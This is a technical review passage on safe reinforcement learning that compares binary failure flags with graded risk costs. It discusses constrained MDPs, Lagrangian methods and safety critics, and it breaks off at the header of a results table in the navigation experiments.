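# Graded risk costs and binary failure flags in safe reinforcement learning

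## How safe reinforcement learning represents danger

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an *agent*, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation (such as a robot's position, speed and sensor readings), and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the task is going well. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward. An *episode* is one run, from a starting state until the robot reaches its goal or time runs out. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ before it is added to the total, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$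 is a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps in is multiplied by about 0.37.

Reinforcement learning systems make errors as they learn, and some errors are unacceptable, such as a factory robot injuring the person next to it. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that deals with such errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it also matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints, during training or in use.

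The simplest way to represent danger to an agent is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever something goes wrong, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high safety costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

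### Reward under a cost limit

The standard answer is to keep the two quantities apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, gives the agent a second signal beside the reward, the *cost*, and puts a ceiling on its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

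Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and $d$ is the cost limit. The designer has to say only how much cost is tolerable, and no longer how much reward a collision is worth. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list variants with constraints on the average cost per step, constraints that the total must satisfy with a given probability, and constraints on each step separately.

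The limit in the formula applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it even if it does something terrible in one episode out of a hundred and acts safely in the other ninety-nine. Only a limit of $d = 0$ allows no cost at all. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) point out in *AutoCost* that if costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means zero cost at every step.

The formula also leaves open what the cost measures. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) used it for two different things. In one set of experiments, the cost was the torque that simulated robots applied to their joints, with a ceiling of 25% on the average to limit wear on the motors. Those experiments involved no failure event. In another set, a rover crossed a grid where the shorter routes ran past more rocks. A crash ended the episode, and the limit applied to the probability of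 crashing (1% in one version, 50% in another).

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by training the agent on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, the reward minus a multiple of the cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's total cost is over the limit $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this procedure converges to the best policy that respects the limit if given unlimited data. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that $\lambda$ behaves like a running sum of past excesses. It is still small when the agent first breaks the limit and still large after the agent has come back under it, so cost and $\lambda$ oscillate out of step with each other.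 They borrowed a fix from control engineering, making $\lambda$ also respond to the present excess and to how fast the excess is changing. This damped the oscillations but evidently did not eliminate them, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still describe oscillations and frequent violations in both the classical and the improved version. Lagrangian methods remain popular, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) calls them dominant among methods that learn without a model of the environment.

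Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, tries to keep cost within the limit at every update instead of only at the end of training. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses them to estimate how a small change to the policy would alter expected reward and expected cost. It then picks the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under $d$ and the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are accurate only for small changes. If no such change exists, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. Achiam and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit, but the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it is loose in practice. CPO is also harder to implement, and plain Lagrangian algorithms did as well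 or better in a 2019 comparison, cited by Stooke and colleagues, on OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks, Safety Gym. Researchers still build on CPO, for instance in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

Both families take the cost as given. Whatever number the designer supplies is what they hold under the limit.

### One robot and two costs

Take a wheeled robot that has to drive past obstacles to reach a goal. A *failure* is an event that the designer wants never to happen, and here it means touching an obstacle. Let $x$ be the distance in metres to the nearest one. A *failure flag* is a cost of 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else (many papers call it an indicator cost or a binary cost). A *graded cost* also takes values between safe and failed. For this robot:

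$$c_{\text{flag}}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x=0\\ 0 & x>0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad c_{\text{graded}}(x)=\max(0,\ 1-x)$$

The graded cost and the binary flag are both 1 on contact and both 0 at a distance of a metre or more. They differ at distances in between. At ten centimetres, for example, the graded cost is 0.9 but the flag is 0, the same as if there were no obstacle nearby.

Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) use a cost of this general kind in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*. The cost is 0 for a safe state, 1 for a failed state, and in between for a state in danger. They suggest basing it on laser-measured distance for driving tasks, and on the block's tilt angle for a robot arm that pushes a block. They set the *warning threshold*, the graded cost at which a state counts as dangerous, at 0.5. For the wheeled robot, this threshold makes every position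 within half a metre of an obstacle a *danger state*.

A flag is often computed from a graded quantity. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) computes the collision cost from a signed number, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required safe distance. The flag is 1 when this number is zero or below, but it doesn't record the number's size. Such a signed number is called a *safety margin*, and it is positive while the agent is safe and negative once it has failed.

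The flag's expected total over an episode depends on whether the episode ends at the first contact. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) built navigation tasks of both kinds in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. In some, touching an obstacle ends the episode, while in others the robot can drive straight through the obstacle and continue. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is the probability of a collision when contact ends the episode. When the episode continues, it is the average number of time steps spent in contact, so one long scrape may count as much as twenty brief touches.

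In the second case, a designer can still cap the probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by subtracting a small constant from the flag. If an episode has $T+1$ steps and the tolerable probability of ever being unsafe is $\delta$, the cost is $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ in an unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ in a safe one. Without discounting, the total over an episode is then the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Holding the expected total at or below zero keeps the average number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that average. The constraint is stricter than the probability target, because a policy that fails very rarely, but for a long stretch each time, could meet the target and still break the constraint. Discounting adds a small error that vanishes as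 $\gamma$ approaches 1. In practice, the paper trains on a smoothed version of this cost, which changes gradually between safe and unsafe states instead of jumping.

### Three jobs for one number

That last substitution is common, and it makes sense because a cost can do three separate jobs, which need not all use the same number. It can score the finished policy, as when someone runs the trained robot for a thousand episodes and counts the contacts. It can shape what the policy learns, as part of the sum that the training algorithm keeps low. Or it can trigger a protective response at the moment of danger, such as braking or replacing the chosen action with a safer one.

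Achiam and colleagues already divided the work in 2017. Their robots incurred a cost of 1 in an unsafe state. For training, in most of their tasks, they added a graded term to the flag, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They then compared policies trained with and without the extra term, scoring both by the flag alone, and the extra term generally brought the flag total closer to the limit. So the graded number shaped and the flag scored. (Their main learning curves mostly plot the combined cost, on the ground that this is what the algorithm actually constrains. It is a fair reason, but a reader who wants to know about failures has to look at the other comparison.)

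He and colleagues formalized the division. They call the problem's original cost *extrinsic* and any cost added for training *intrinsic*, and they search automatically for the intrinsic cost that leaves the trained policy with the least extrinsic cost. Tessler and colleagues instead train the policy with a "guiding" penalty and use the original constraint to decide whether $\lambda$ goes up or down. They prove that this ends in a policy within the limit, provided that the original constraint holds wherever training can settle, meaning at any policy that no small change would improve as measured by the guiding penalty. For the wheeled robot, this condition requires that any policy whose graded cost can't be lowered by small changes also hits obstacles no more often than the limit allows. Whether this is true depends on the graded cost and the task.

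A method can shape learning without changing the constraint. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) does this for training on recorded data. A monitor stops each recorded run at its first violation, and a model then spreads the resulting cost over the run's individual steps, so that the agent gets a signal at each one. Each run's total cost must stay the same, so the same policies meet the limit. The wheeled robot's graded cost, by contrast, changes the constraint, because a pass at half a metre with no contact adds to the graded total but not to the flag total.

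A risk number used to trigger an intervention need not be added to any total. When the graded cost reaches 0.5, the algorithm of Hsu and colleagues looks up actions that previously got the agent out of danger in similar states, and if the policy's choice is not among them, it substitutes one that is. A *safety critic*, a learned function that predicts future failure from a state and an action, can also serve as the trigger. García and Fernández made roughly this distinction in 2015 when they divided the field into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores, although they noted that changing the objective also changes exploration.

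Much of the argument over graded costs is about which of these uses the graded number should have. Marchesini and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues start from nearly the same observation, that a binary flag leaves out the danger around a failure, but they use the missing information in opposite ways. Marchesini and colleagues subtract a graded penalty from the reward, while Hsu and colleagues insist that intermediate values are "warning signals for the agent instead of the cost to be minimized". Both groups judge the result by counting failures. If the wheeled robot is 40 centimetres from a wall, where its graded cost is 0.6, they would agree that nothing has gone wrong yet but disagree on whether training should reduce that cost.

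Safe reinforcement learning can represent danger in four ways. The simplest is to train on the failure flag alone, so that the policy learns only from collisions. Marchesini and colleagues propose replacing the flag in training with a graded penalty, which lets the agent learn from risky decisions before they end in a collision. Hsu and colleagues propose minimising failures and using a graded measure of risk only to trigger a protective response. The fourth approach uses a signed safety margin and judges a path by the lowest margin anywhere along it, rather than by a total.

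Deep safe reinforcement learning has usually represented danger with a binary flag. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many algorithms adopt binary flags, and He and colleagues wrote in 2023 that recent approaches "usually adopt" them. Marchesini and colleagues said the same that year and gave the difficulty of quantifying risk across the state space as a reason. This pattern does not hold across the whole field. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) says that most related work assumes numeric safety values, and *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) makes a similar remark about earlier work that aims to guarantee safety at every time step. Both papers describe binary feedback as neglected, and as important because it is often all that a human supervisor can give. The flag is still common in recent benchmarks for deep safe reinforcement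 learning. Of the five kinds of constraint in *CRAX* (2026), three use a purely binary cost, one can use either a binary or a graded cost, and only the height limit is always graded.

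## The case for training on failure flags alone

To train the wheeled robot on its failure flag, a designer needs only a way to detect contact, such as a bumper switch. A graded cost takes more judgement. The robot's graded cost depends only on distance, so at a given distance it is the same whether the robot is creeping alongside a wall or driving straight at it. To give those two situations different costs, the designer must work out how speed and heading add to the danger. With the flag, the agent learns this from its own collisions.

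The flag also measures exactly what the designer wants to reduce. A policy can lower its total graded cost by passing obstacles at 80 centimetres instead of 60, while still hitting them just as often. It can lower its undiscounted total of flags only by spending less time in contact with obstacles or, where contact ends the episode, by colliding less often.

### Adding up flags gives the probability of failure

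Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, built a method on that last case. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to make the same number also reflect the cost of an explosion that could kill people. A large penalty would generally teach the agent to avoid explosions, but nobody would know how probable an explosion still was. So they define the *risk* of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ separately, as the probability that the agent ever enters an error state:

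$$\rho^\pi(x)=P\left(\text{some } x_i \text{ is an error state}\mid x_0=x\right)$$

If a failure ends the episode, this is also the expected sum of failure flags, because exactly one flag is 1 in an episode with a failure and none is in any other:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]=1\cdot P(\text{failure})+0\cdot P(\text{no failure})=P(\text{failure})$$

If 30 out of 1,000 episodes end in a collision, the failure flag's average total per episode is 0.03. A cost limit of $d=0.01$ therefore means that at most one episode in a hundred may end in failure, which a plant manager or a regulator can understand. A limit of 0.01 on a graded total can't be read as a failure rate.

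Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm scores a policy by $\xi V-\rho$, where $V$ is the expected reward, $\rho$ is the risk, and $\xi$ is a weight. It starts at $\xi=0$, so the agent first learns the least risky policy it can find, which shows whether the risk limit is achievable. The algorithm then raises $\xi$ step by step until the risk of some state passes the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki tested it on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of which were error states along two edges. The agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time, and the risk limit was 13%. A policy that considered only reward broke the limit in two of the other 25 squares and had an average value of 0.46. The least risky policy kept all 25 squares under the limit and had an average value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$, with a policy between those two that also kept all 25 squares under the limit.

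### Discounting hides late failures

The equality no longer holds when the algorithm discounts costs, as in the standard formula for a CMDP. A failure at step $T$ then adds $\gamma^T$ to the total instead of 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 0.37 for step 100 and less than 0.007 for step 500. Under a cost limit of 0.01, a policy could fail in every episode and still satisfy the constraint if it never failed before step 500.

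Discounting can also put two policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of episodes, always at step 10, and another fails in 20%, always at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, their totals are about 0.090 and 0.073, so the policy that fails twice as often has the lower discounted total. This is an exception to the claim that an agent can lower the flag's total only by failing less, because it can also lower a discounted total by failing later.

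Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They still suggest using it for learning, because their algorithm may oscillate if it discounts the reward but not the risk. The agent learns from the discounted estimate, and the algorithm uses a separate, undiscounted estimate to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. On the grid, this gave the same final policy as before.

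*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Under this interpretation, the discounted total of failure flags is the probability that the agent fails before the episode stops at random, which at $\gamma=0.99$ happens after 100 steps on average. Most robots have much longer jobs, but the discounted total approaches the failure probability for the whole job as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this convergence for a closely related quantity, the discounted measure of whether an agent can reach a given state.

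*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same shrinkage in a method that estimates the probability of reaching a goal without failing. On a long route, the factor $\gamma^T$ makes the estimate small even when success is very likely. That error is on the cautious side, but with a failure flag the same factor understates the danger.

### Finding every unsafe action from one bit

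A flag contains very little information, but it may be enough if the aim is only to rule out unsafe actions. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give the agent a one-bit *damage signal* at each step, which works like a failure flag. They argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because an action is either safe or unsafe.

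The first setting is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage while the rest never do. The agent discards a machine the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe one. A machine that causes damage on 5% of pulls lasts 20 pulls on average. The expected number of pulls on unsafe machines is therefore finite, however long the agent plays. If the agent were instead looking for the machine with the best payout, its expected losses from trying worse machines would grow without limit.

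In a task with many steps, an action can do damage long after the agent takes it. For this case the algorithm keeps a table with one entry, $B(s,a)$, for each combination of a state and an action. Every entry starts at 0, meaning that the agent has no evidence of danger. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, arriving in state $s'$ and receiving the damage signal $D$, the agent updates the entry:

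$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-D)+\max_{a'}B(s',a')$$

The logarithm is 0 if there was no damage and $-\infty$ if there was. Because the agent does no averaging, a single damaging event sets the entry to $-\infty$ permanently. The last term passes this value back to earlier actions. Once every action in $s'$ has an entry of $-\infty$, any action that the agent sees lead to $s'$ gets one too.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the table becomes completely correct after a finite expected number of samples $T$:

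$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ here is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can happen at all. $L$ is the *lag*, the longest that the agent may have to wait to see the damage from an unsafe action. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho=0.1$ and a lag of 5, the bound is about 144,000 samples. They admit that it is loose. The same number also bounds how many unsafe actions the agent takes along the way, on average. For comparison, they cite a bound for learning a nearly optimal policy that contains $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$. (That bound doesn't contain $L$ or $1/\rho$, so the advantage shrinks if some transitions are very rare.)

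The proof needs strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to sample any combination of them it has not yet ruled out. For a robot, this would mean that an engineer could start it in any such position and at any such speed. The agent also has to cause some damage in order to learn. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* avoids this damage, under assumptions of its own, by having the agent ask a supervisor for yes-or-no labels before it acts.

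The standard of safety is also extreme, since a safe action is one after which the agent can avoid damage with probability 1. If every action on a factory floor carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, every action is unsafe, and with enough samples the algorithm would rule out all of them. Castellano and colleagues also consider a looser version in which the agent may suffer a fixed number of damaging events per run. The agent's state includes the number it has left, an idea that *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) develops further. A robot could then be allowed three scrapes, but it would still have to avoid a fourth with probability 1.

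They tested the table on a simulated robot that drives at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot first spent two million episodes learning which actions were unsafe. It then learned to reach a goal with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, using only the actions the table still allowed. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. Q-learning without the table, which instead received a penalty of 100 for hitting a wall, reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs both after 20,000 episodes of training and after 50,000. The difference is large, but the agent without the table did not get the two million extra episodes of experience.

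### A Bellman equation for yes-or-no safety

A table can't list every state of a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, so researchers usually use a neural network as the safety critic instead. They train it with a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next state. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where that value can only be 0 or 1.

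They consider a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, with a finite set of actions. Let $i(s)$ be the failure flag for state $s$. Let $b^*(s,a)$ be 1 if failure is unavoidable once the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if the agent can still avoid failure forever. Then, with $s'$ as the next state,

$$b^*(s,a)=i(s)+\left(1-i(s)\right)\min_{a'}b^*(s',a')$$

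This is a logical OR over time. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ is unsafe if the agent has already failed, or if every action available in the next state is unsafe. The paper's example is a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's failure flag is still 0, but $b^*$ is 1 for every action the driver could take.

An ordinary Bellman equation has exactly one solution because of its discount factor, $\gamma$. Putting two different guesses into the right-hand side produces two new guesses that are at most $\gamma$ times as far apart, so repeating this leads to the same answer from any starting point. An operation that shrinks distances this way is called a *contraction*. The binary equation has no discount factor and is not a contraction, so it can have several solutions.

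For example, suppose a robot is in a locked room and its only action is to stay put. The next state is the same as the current one, so the equation reduces to $b=b$, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. With a discount factor, it would be $b=\gamma b$, and only 0 would work. If there are two such rooms with no door between them, the binary equation has four solutions: both rooms are safe, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is.

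Castellano and colleagues prove that all but one of the equation's solutions are trustworthy. The exception, which they call spurious, is useless because it labels every action in every state unsafe. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states with at least one action labelled 0. An agent that starts in $C$ and takes only actions labelled 0 stays in $C$ forever and never fails, because the equation allows an action the label 0 only if the current state has not failed and the next state also has an action labelled 0. No state outside $C$ can reach $C$. If a state that has not failed had an action leading into $C$, the equation would label that action 0, and the state would belong to $C$.

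So an exact solution may wrongly classify a safe state, such as the second room in the two-room example, as unsafe, but it can't classify a doomed state as safe. Each $C$ in the theorem is *maximal* only in the sense that it includes every state that can reach it, so it may still leave out safe states that have no route into it.

The solution a method finds depends on where it starts. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with another Bellman-type operator that need not be a contraction, and reaches the desired solution by iterating down from an upper bound. The corresponding start for the binary equation is to label every unfailed state safe. The first pass then marks as unsafe the states one step from unavoidable failure, the second pass those two steps away, and so on. If every state starts out labelled unsafe, the labels never change. The table in the 2021 work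 also starts with everything marked safe. A neural network is harder to control, because training it on one state also changes its output for others, and unsafe labels can spread.

The 2024 method prevents this with data that the designer knows to be safe, such as states near a system's resting point or recordings of a safe policy. If one action keeps the label 0, the all-unsafe solution is impossible, and every state that can reach the known safe region must also count as safe. The training procedure first fits the network to the safe examples. The agent then runs some episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe. The procedure uses the equation to label the recorded steps and adds those labelled unsafe to the training data. It then trains the network until it gets every label right, recalculates the labels with the equation, and repeats these two steps until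 the network's labels match the recalculated ones.

The theorem does not fully apply to the trained network, because it concerns functions that satisfy the equation at every state, while the procedure checks only the known safe examples and the recorded steps with unsafe labels. Between those points, the network could mistake safe for unsafe or unsafe for safe. Castellano and colleagues claim only to have observed that the safe data helps prevent a collapse into the all-unsafe solution.

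Most researchers restore the contraction by adding a discount factor instead. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still does so for critics based on signed safety margins, whose undiscounted equation has the same problem. Discounting makes the critic's values less accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic trained on failure flags gives a state 100 steps from certain failure a value of 0.37 instead of 1, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the agent treats a state as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues object that there is no straightforward way to choose this threshold, and that a cautious choice stops the agent from exploring.

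### The pendulum experiment

Castellano and colleagues compared the two approaches on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor at its base keeps it up. The state consisted of the rod's angle and speed of rotation. The agent could choose from five torques, and failure meant falling past the horizontal. Each episode started in a safe state and ended at failure or after 200 steps. The known safe data was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position.

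The baseline was a critic that Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019. It learns from a signed distance, here the angle that remains before the rod reaches the horizontal, and treats an action as safe if the action's value is above a chosen threshold. Across five random seeds, training with the flag-based critic produced significantly fewer failures. After training, its policy was safe in all or nearly all test episodes (the safety rate is described as perfect in the paper's text and as almost perfect in a figure caption). The distance-based critic was perfectly safe only with strict thresholds, which restricted the agent to a narrower range of actions.

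This result does not show that flags are better than distances, because the two methods differed in several other ways. Only the flag-based critic started with examples of safe behaviour, which must have helped it avoid failures early in training. The agents also had different exploration settings, and the number of failures during training depends on how an agent explores as well as on what its critic has learned. The distance-based method's settings came from *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* and may not have been ideal for this pendulum.

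The competing method also used a discount factor, but this probably mattered less, because a factor of 0.9999 still leaves 98% of the weight after 200 steps. A fairer test would give the safe examples to both critics, or train the new method once on flags and once on distances.

The pendulum is also about as easy as such problems get. It has two state variables and no randomness, and its safe region is small enough to compute with standard tools from control theory. The agent's only task was to stay up, so the experiment is evidence about using flags to learn which actions to block. It does not show how well flags work as a cost the agent must trade off against reward.

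### Flags on larger robots

More recent work has trained much more complicated robots with the flag as the only safety signal. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used twelve simulated tasks in which four-legged robots, humanoids and simple vehicles had to reach a goal, and a fall or entry into a hazard area ended the episode. It builds on an existing method that learns from recorded runs by treating the places the robot later reached as examples of goals its actions lead to. That method ignores how long each run lasted, so it rates an action that gets the robot to the goal just before it falls over as highly as one that gets it there and keeps it standing.

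Li and colleagues added a small network that predicts *survival mass*, the probability that a randomly chosen future moment comes before any failure, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. This equals 1 minus the discounted total of flags, apart from a one-step difference in counting. Policy updates give higher scores to actions with a higher predicted survival mass. Average survival time rose in all twelve tasks. In a version with smaller networks, a humanoid's average time before falling rose from 114 steps to 413, out of a possible 1,000, which is still far from safe. In five tasks, the robot reached its goal in a smaller share of episodes than before.

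These robots had a simulated laser scanner that detected walls and obstacles. This is a good reply to the worry that a flag leaves out how close the danger is, because the policy can get that information from its observations and doesn't necessarily need it in the cost as well. But the main comparison was with the same method without the correction, so it doesn't show whether a graded cost would have done better. Li and colleagues also limit their claims to tasks in which failure ends the episode.

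Other methods work worse with a flag. *COP-Q* (2026) trains several safety critics and uses how their estimates vary together. When the researchers replaced its usual safety signal with a binary one, the critics' estimates became so similar that this calculation was unreliable. The method lost its safety advantage over a simpler baseline, and training became particularly unstable for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. This was partly because COP-Q depends on differences between its critics. The binary signal was also the same at nearly every step, so the critics had little to learn from until the robot fell.

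## The case for replacing the flag with a graded penalty

An agent that trains on a failure flag learns about danger only by failing. As it improves, it fails less often and has fewer examples to learn from. Researchers call such a signal *sparse*, because nearly all of it is zeros. Suppose the wheeled robot now collides in one episode out of 1,000, and the training algorithm updates the policy after every batch of 30 episodes. The probability that a batch contains at least one collision is

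$$1-0.999^{30}\approx 0.03$$

In the other 97% of batches, every cost is 0, however close the robot came to an obstacle. When a batch of 30 episodes does include a collision, the estimated failure rate is 3.3%, 33 times the true rate. A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 0.001 would lower $\lambda$ a little after each of about 33 batches and then raise it sharply, even though the policy stayed exactly at the limit. With a graded cost, the agent can learn that staying 60 centimetres from an obstacle is better than staying 20 centimetres away, without hitting anything.

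More data would help, but the amount needed is large. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that flag-based estimates become less stable as failures get rarer, and proposes working from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of an episode's total cost $C$ instead. For any limit $\ell$ above the mean, Cantelli's inequality gives

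$$P(C\ge \ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}$$

If an episode's total cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it reaches 12 is at most 1/101, or about 1%. Thirty ordinary episodes give a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation, even if no total comes near 12. This only works if the cost is dense, since the mean and standard deviation of a rare flag are as hard to estimate as its probability. The bound is also conservative because it holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Relying on it therefore rules out some policies that are safe enough.

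There is some evidence that sparse costs cause problems in practice. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), simulated robots on navigation tasks broke their cost limits because their critics underestimated future cost early in training. Changing how the robots explored made little difference on these tasks. The paper attributes the underestimate to sparse costs and concludes that it is the main bottleneck. But it suggests better ways of replaying stored experience, which would leave the flag in place.

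Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, also attribute slow and unstable learning to sparse signals rather than to the number of state variables. Their simulated vehicle received its safety reward only at the end of an episode, and only if it had reached a target without entering an unsafe area. They trained it in stages, first from random starting positions with a large safety reward, then from the real starting position, and finally with the reward adjusted until the policy was about as safe as they required. The policies worked, but on three of four obstacle layouts their successful runs used more control effort than those of a grid-based planner. On one layout, the vehicle never learned to take a shortcut through a gap.

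On the other hand, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, got large improvements with a sparse cost. Their simulated robots incurred a cost whenever they exceeded a speed limit, and a second network scaled down the robot's actions when a critic predicted future cost. The largest improvement was on a two-legged walker, where the total cost during training was 126 times lower than with the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, but only about three times lower than with the best of the five baselines. They ran each method three times and did not compare the sparse cost with a denser one. A robot that earns reward by running probably breaks a speed limit often while it learns, so this flag is much less sparse than one for rare collisions.

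### The violation metric

Marchesini and colleagues argue that with a flag, the agent must visit many unsafe states before it can estimate their cost. They replace the flag with a penalty, which they compute by checking the policy's outputs for situations the robot is not in.

They start from a *property*, a rule that names a region of states and an action to avoid there. Their robot was a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine that sees 11 laser distances plus the distance and direction of its goal. They wrote three properties for it:

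- If there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward.
- If there is an obstacle close to the left, do not turn left.
- If there is an obstacle close to the right, do not turn right.

The region for going forward contains every state in which the front laser reads between 0 and 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other ten readings can have any value, and the goal can be anywhere. The 0.05 limit comes from measuring the smallest distance at which the robot, turning at full speed, can still avoid an obstacle ahead.

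At each step, the algorithm computes the *violation* as follows:

1. It finds the properties whose regions contain the robot's current state.
2. It draws random states from those regions, for example 100 from each.
3. It runs the policy network on every sampled state and checks which action gets the highest score.
4. It calculates the share of samples on which the policy picks the forbidden action, and subtracts this share from the reward.

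Suppose the network gives three actions scores of 3, 1 and 2 in a sampled state, and the first action is forbidden. The policy would choose that action because it has the highest score, so the sample counts as a violation. If 81 of 100 samples are violations, the penalty is 0.81.

Inside a region, this penalty measures how often the policy would make the mistake across many similar sampled states, whereas the wheeled robot's distance cost rises steadily as an obstacle gets closer. Outside all the regions, there is no penalty. A robot at the same spot in front of the same wall might get a penalty of 0.8 early in training and 0.1 later, because the policy has changed. The robot doesn't have to drive into any of these states.

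Hand-written properties miss some dangers, so the algorithm adds a property whenever the robot has an unsafe interaction. The new property pairs the action the robot had just taken with a fixed-size region around the state where the interaction occurred. These additions were necessary because, with the hand-written properties alone, fewer than one property applied to an unsafe state on average.

Marchesini and colleagues checked the sampling approximation against formal verification, in which software examines the whole region and proves how much of it breaks the rule. They ran both on the same ten networks, saved at random points in training. The formal tool gave a mean violation of 76.53%, while sampling gave 76.00% with 100 samples and 76.17% with 10,000. For every property and sample size, the sampled average was too low by less than one percentage point. The formal tool took 2 minutes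 and 37 seconds on average, and sampling took about 0.05 seconds. Since the penalty has to be recalculated throughout training, only sampling is fast enough, though it can't guarantee anything about the states it misses.

### The navigation experiments

Marchesini and colleagues trained the robot in simulated rooms four metres square, with fixed or moving obstacles. The rooms where the robot could drive through obstacles were the most informative, because doing so was a tempting short cut to the goal. In these rooms they compared four methods, all using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. One had no safety signal, one subtracted the failure flag from the reward, and one subtracted the violation. The fourth was Lagrangian, and they set its cost limit to the average cost of the flag-penalty method. Each method had ten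 training runs.

They then took the best model from each run and tested it in a larger room that none of the robots had seen, with fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes. The averages and standard deviations were:

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
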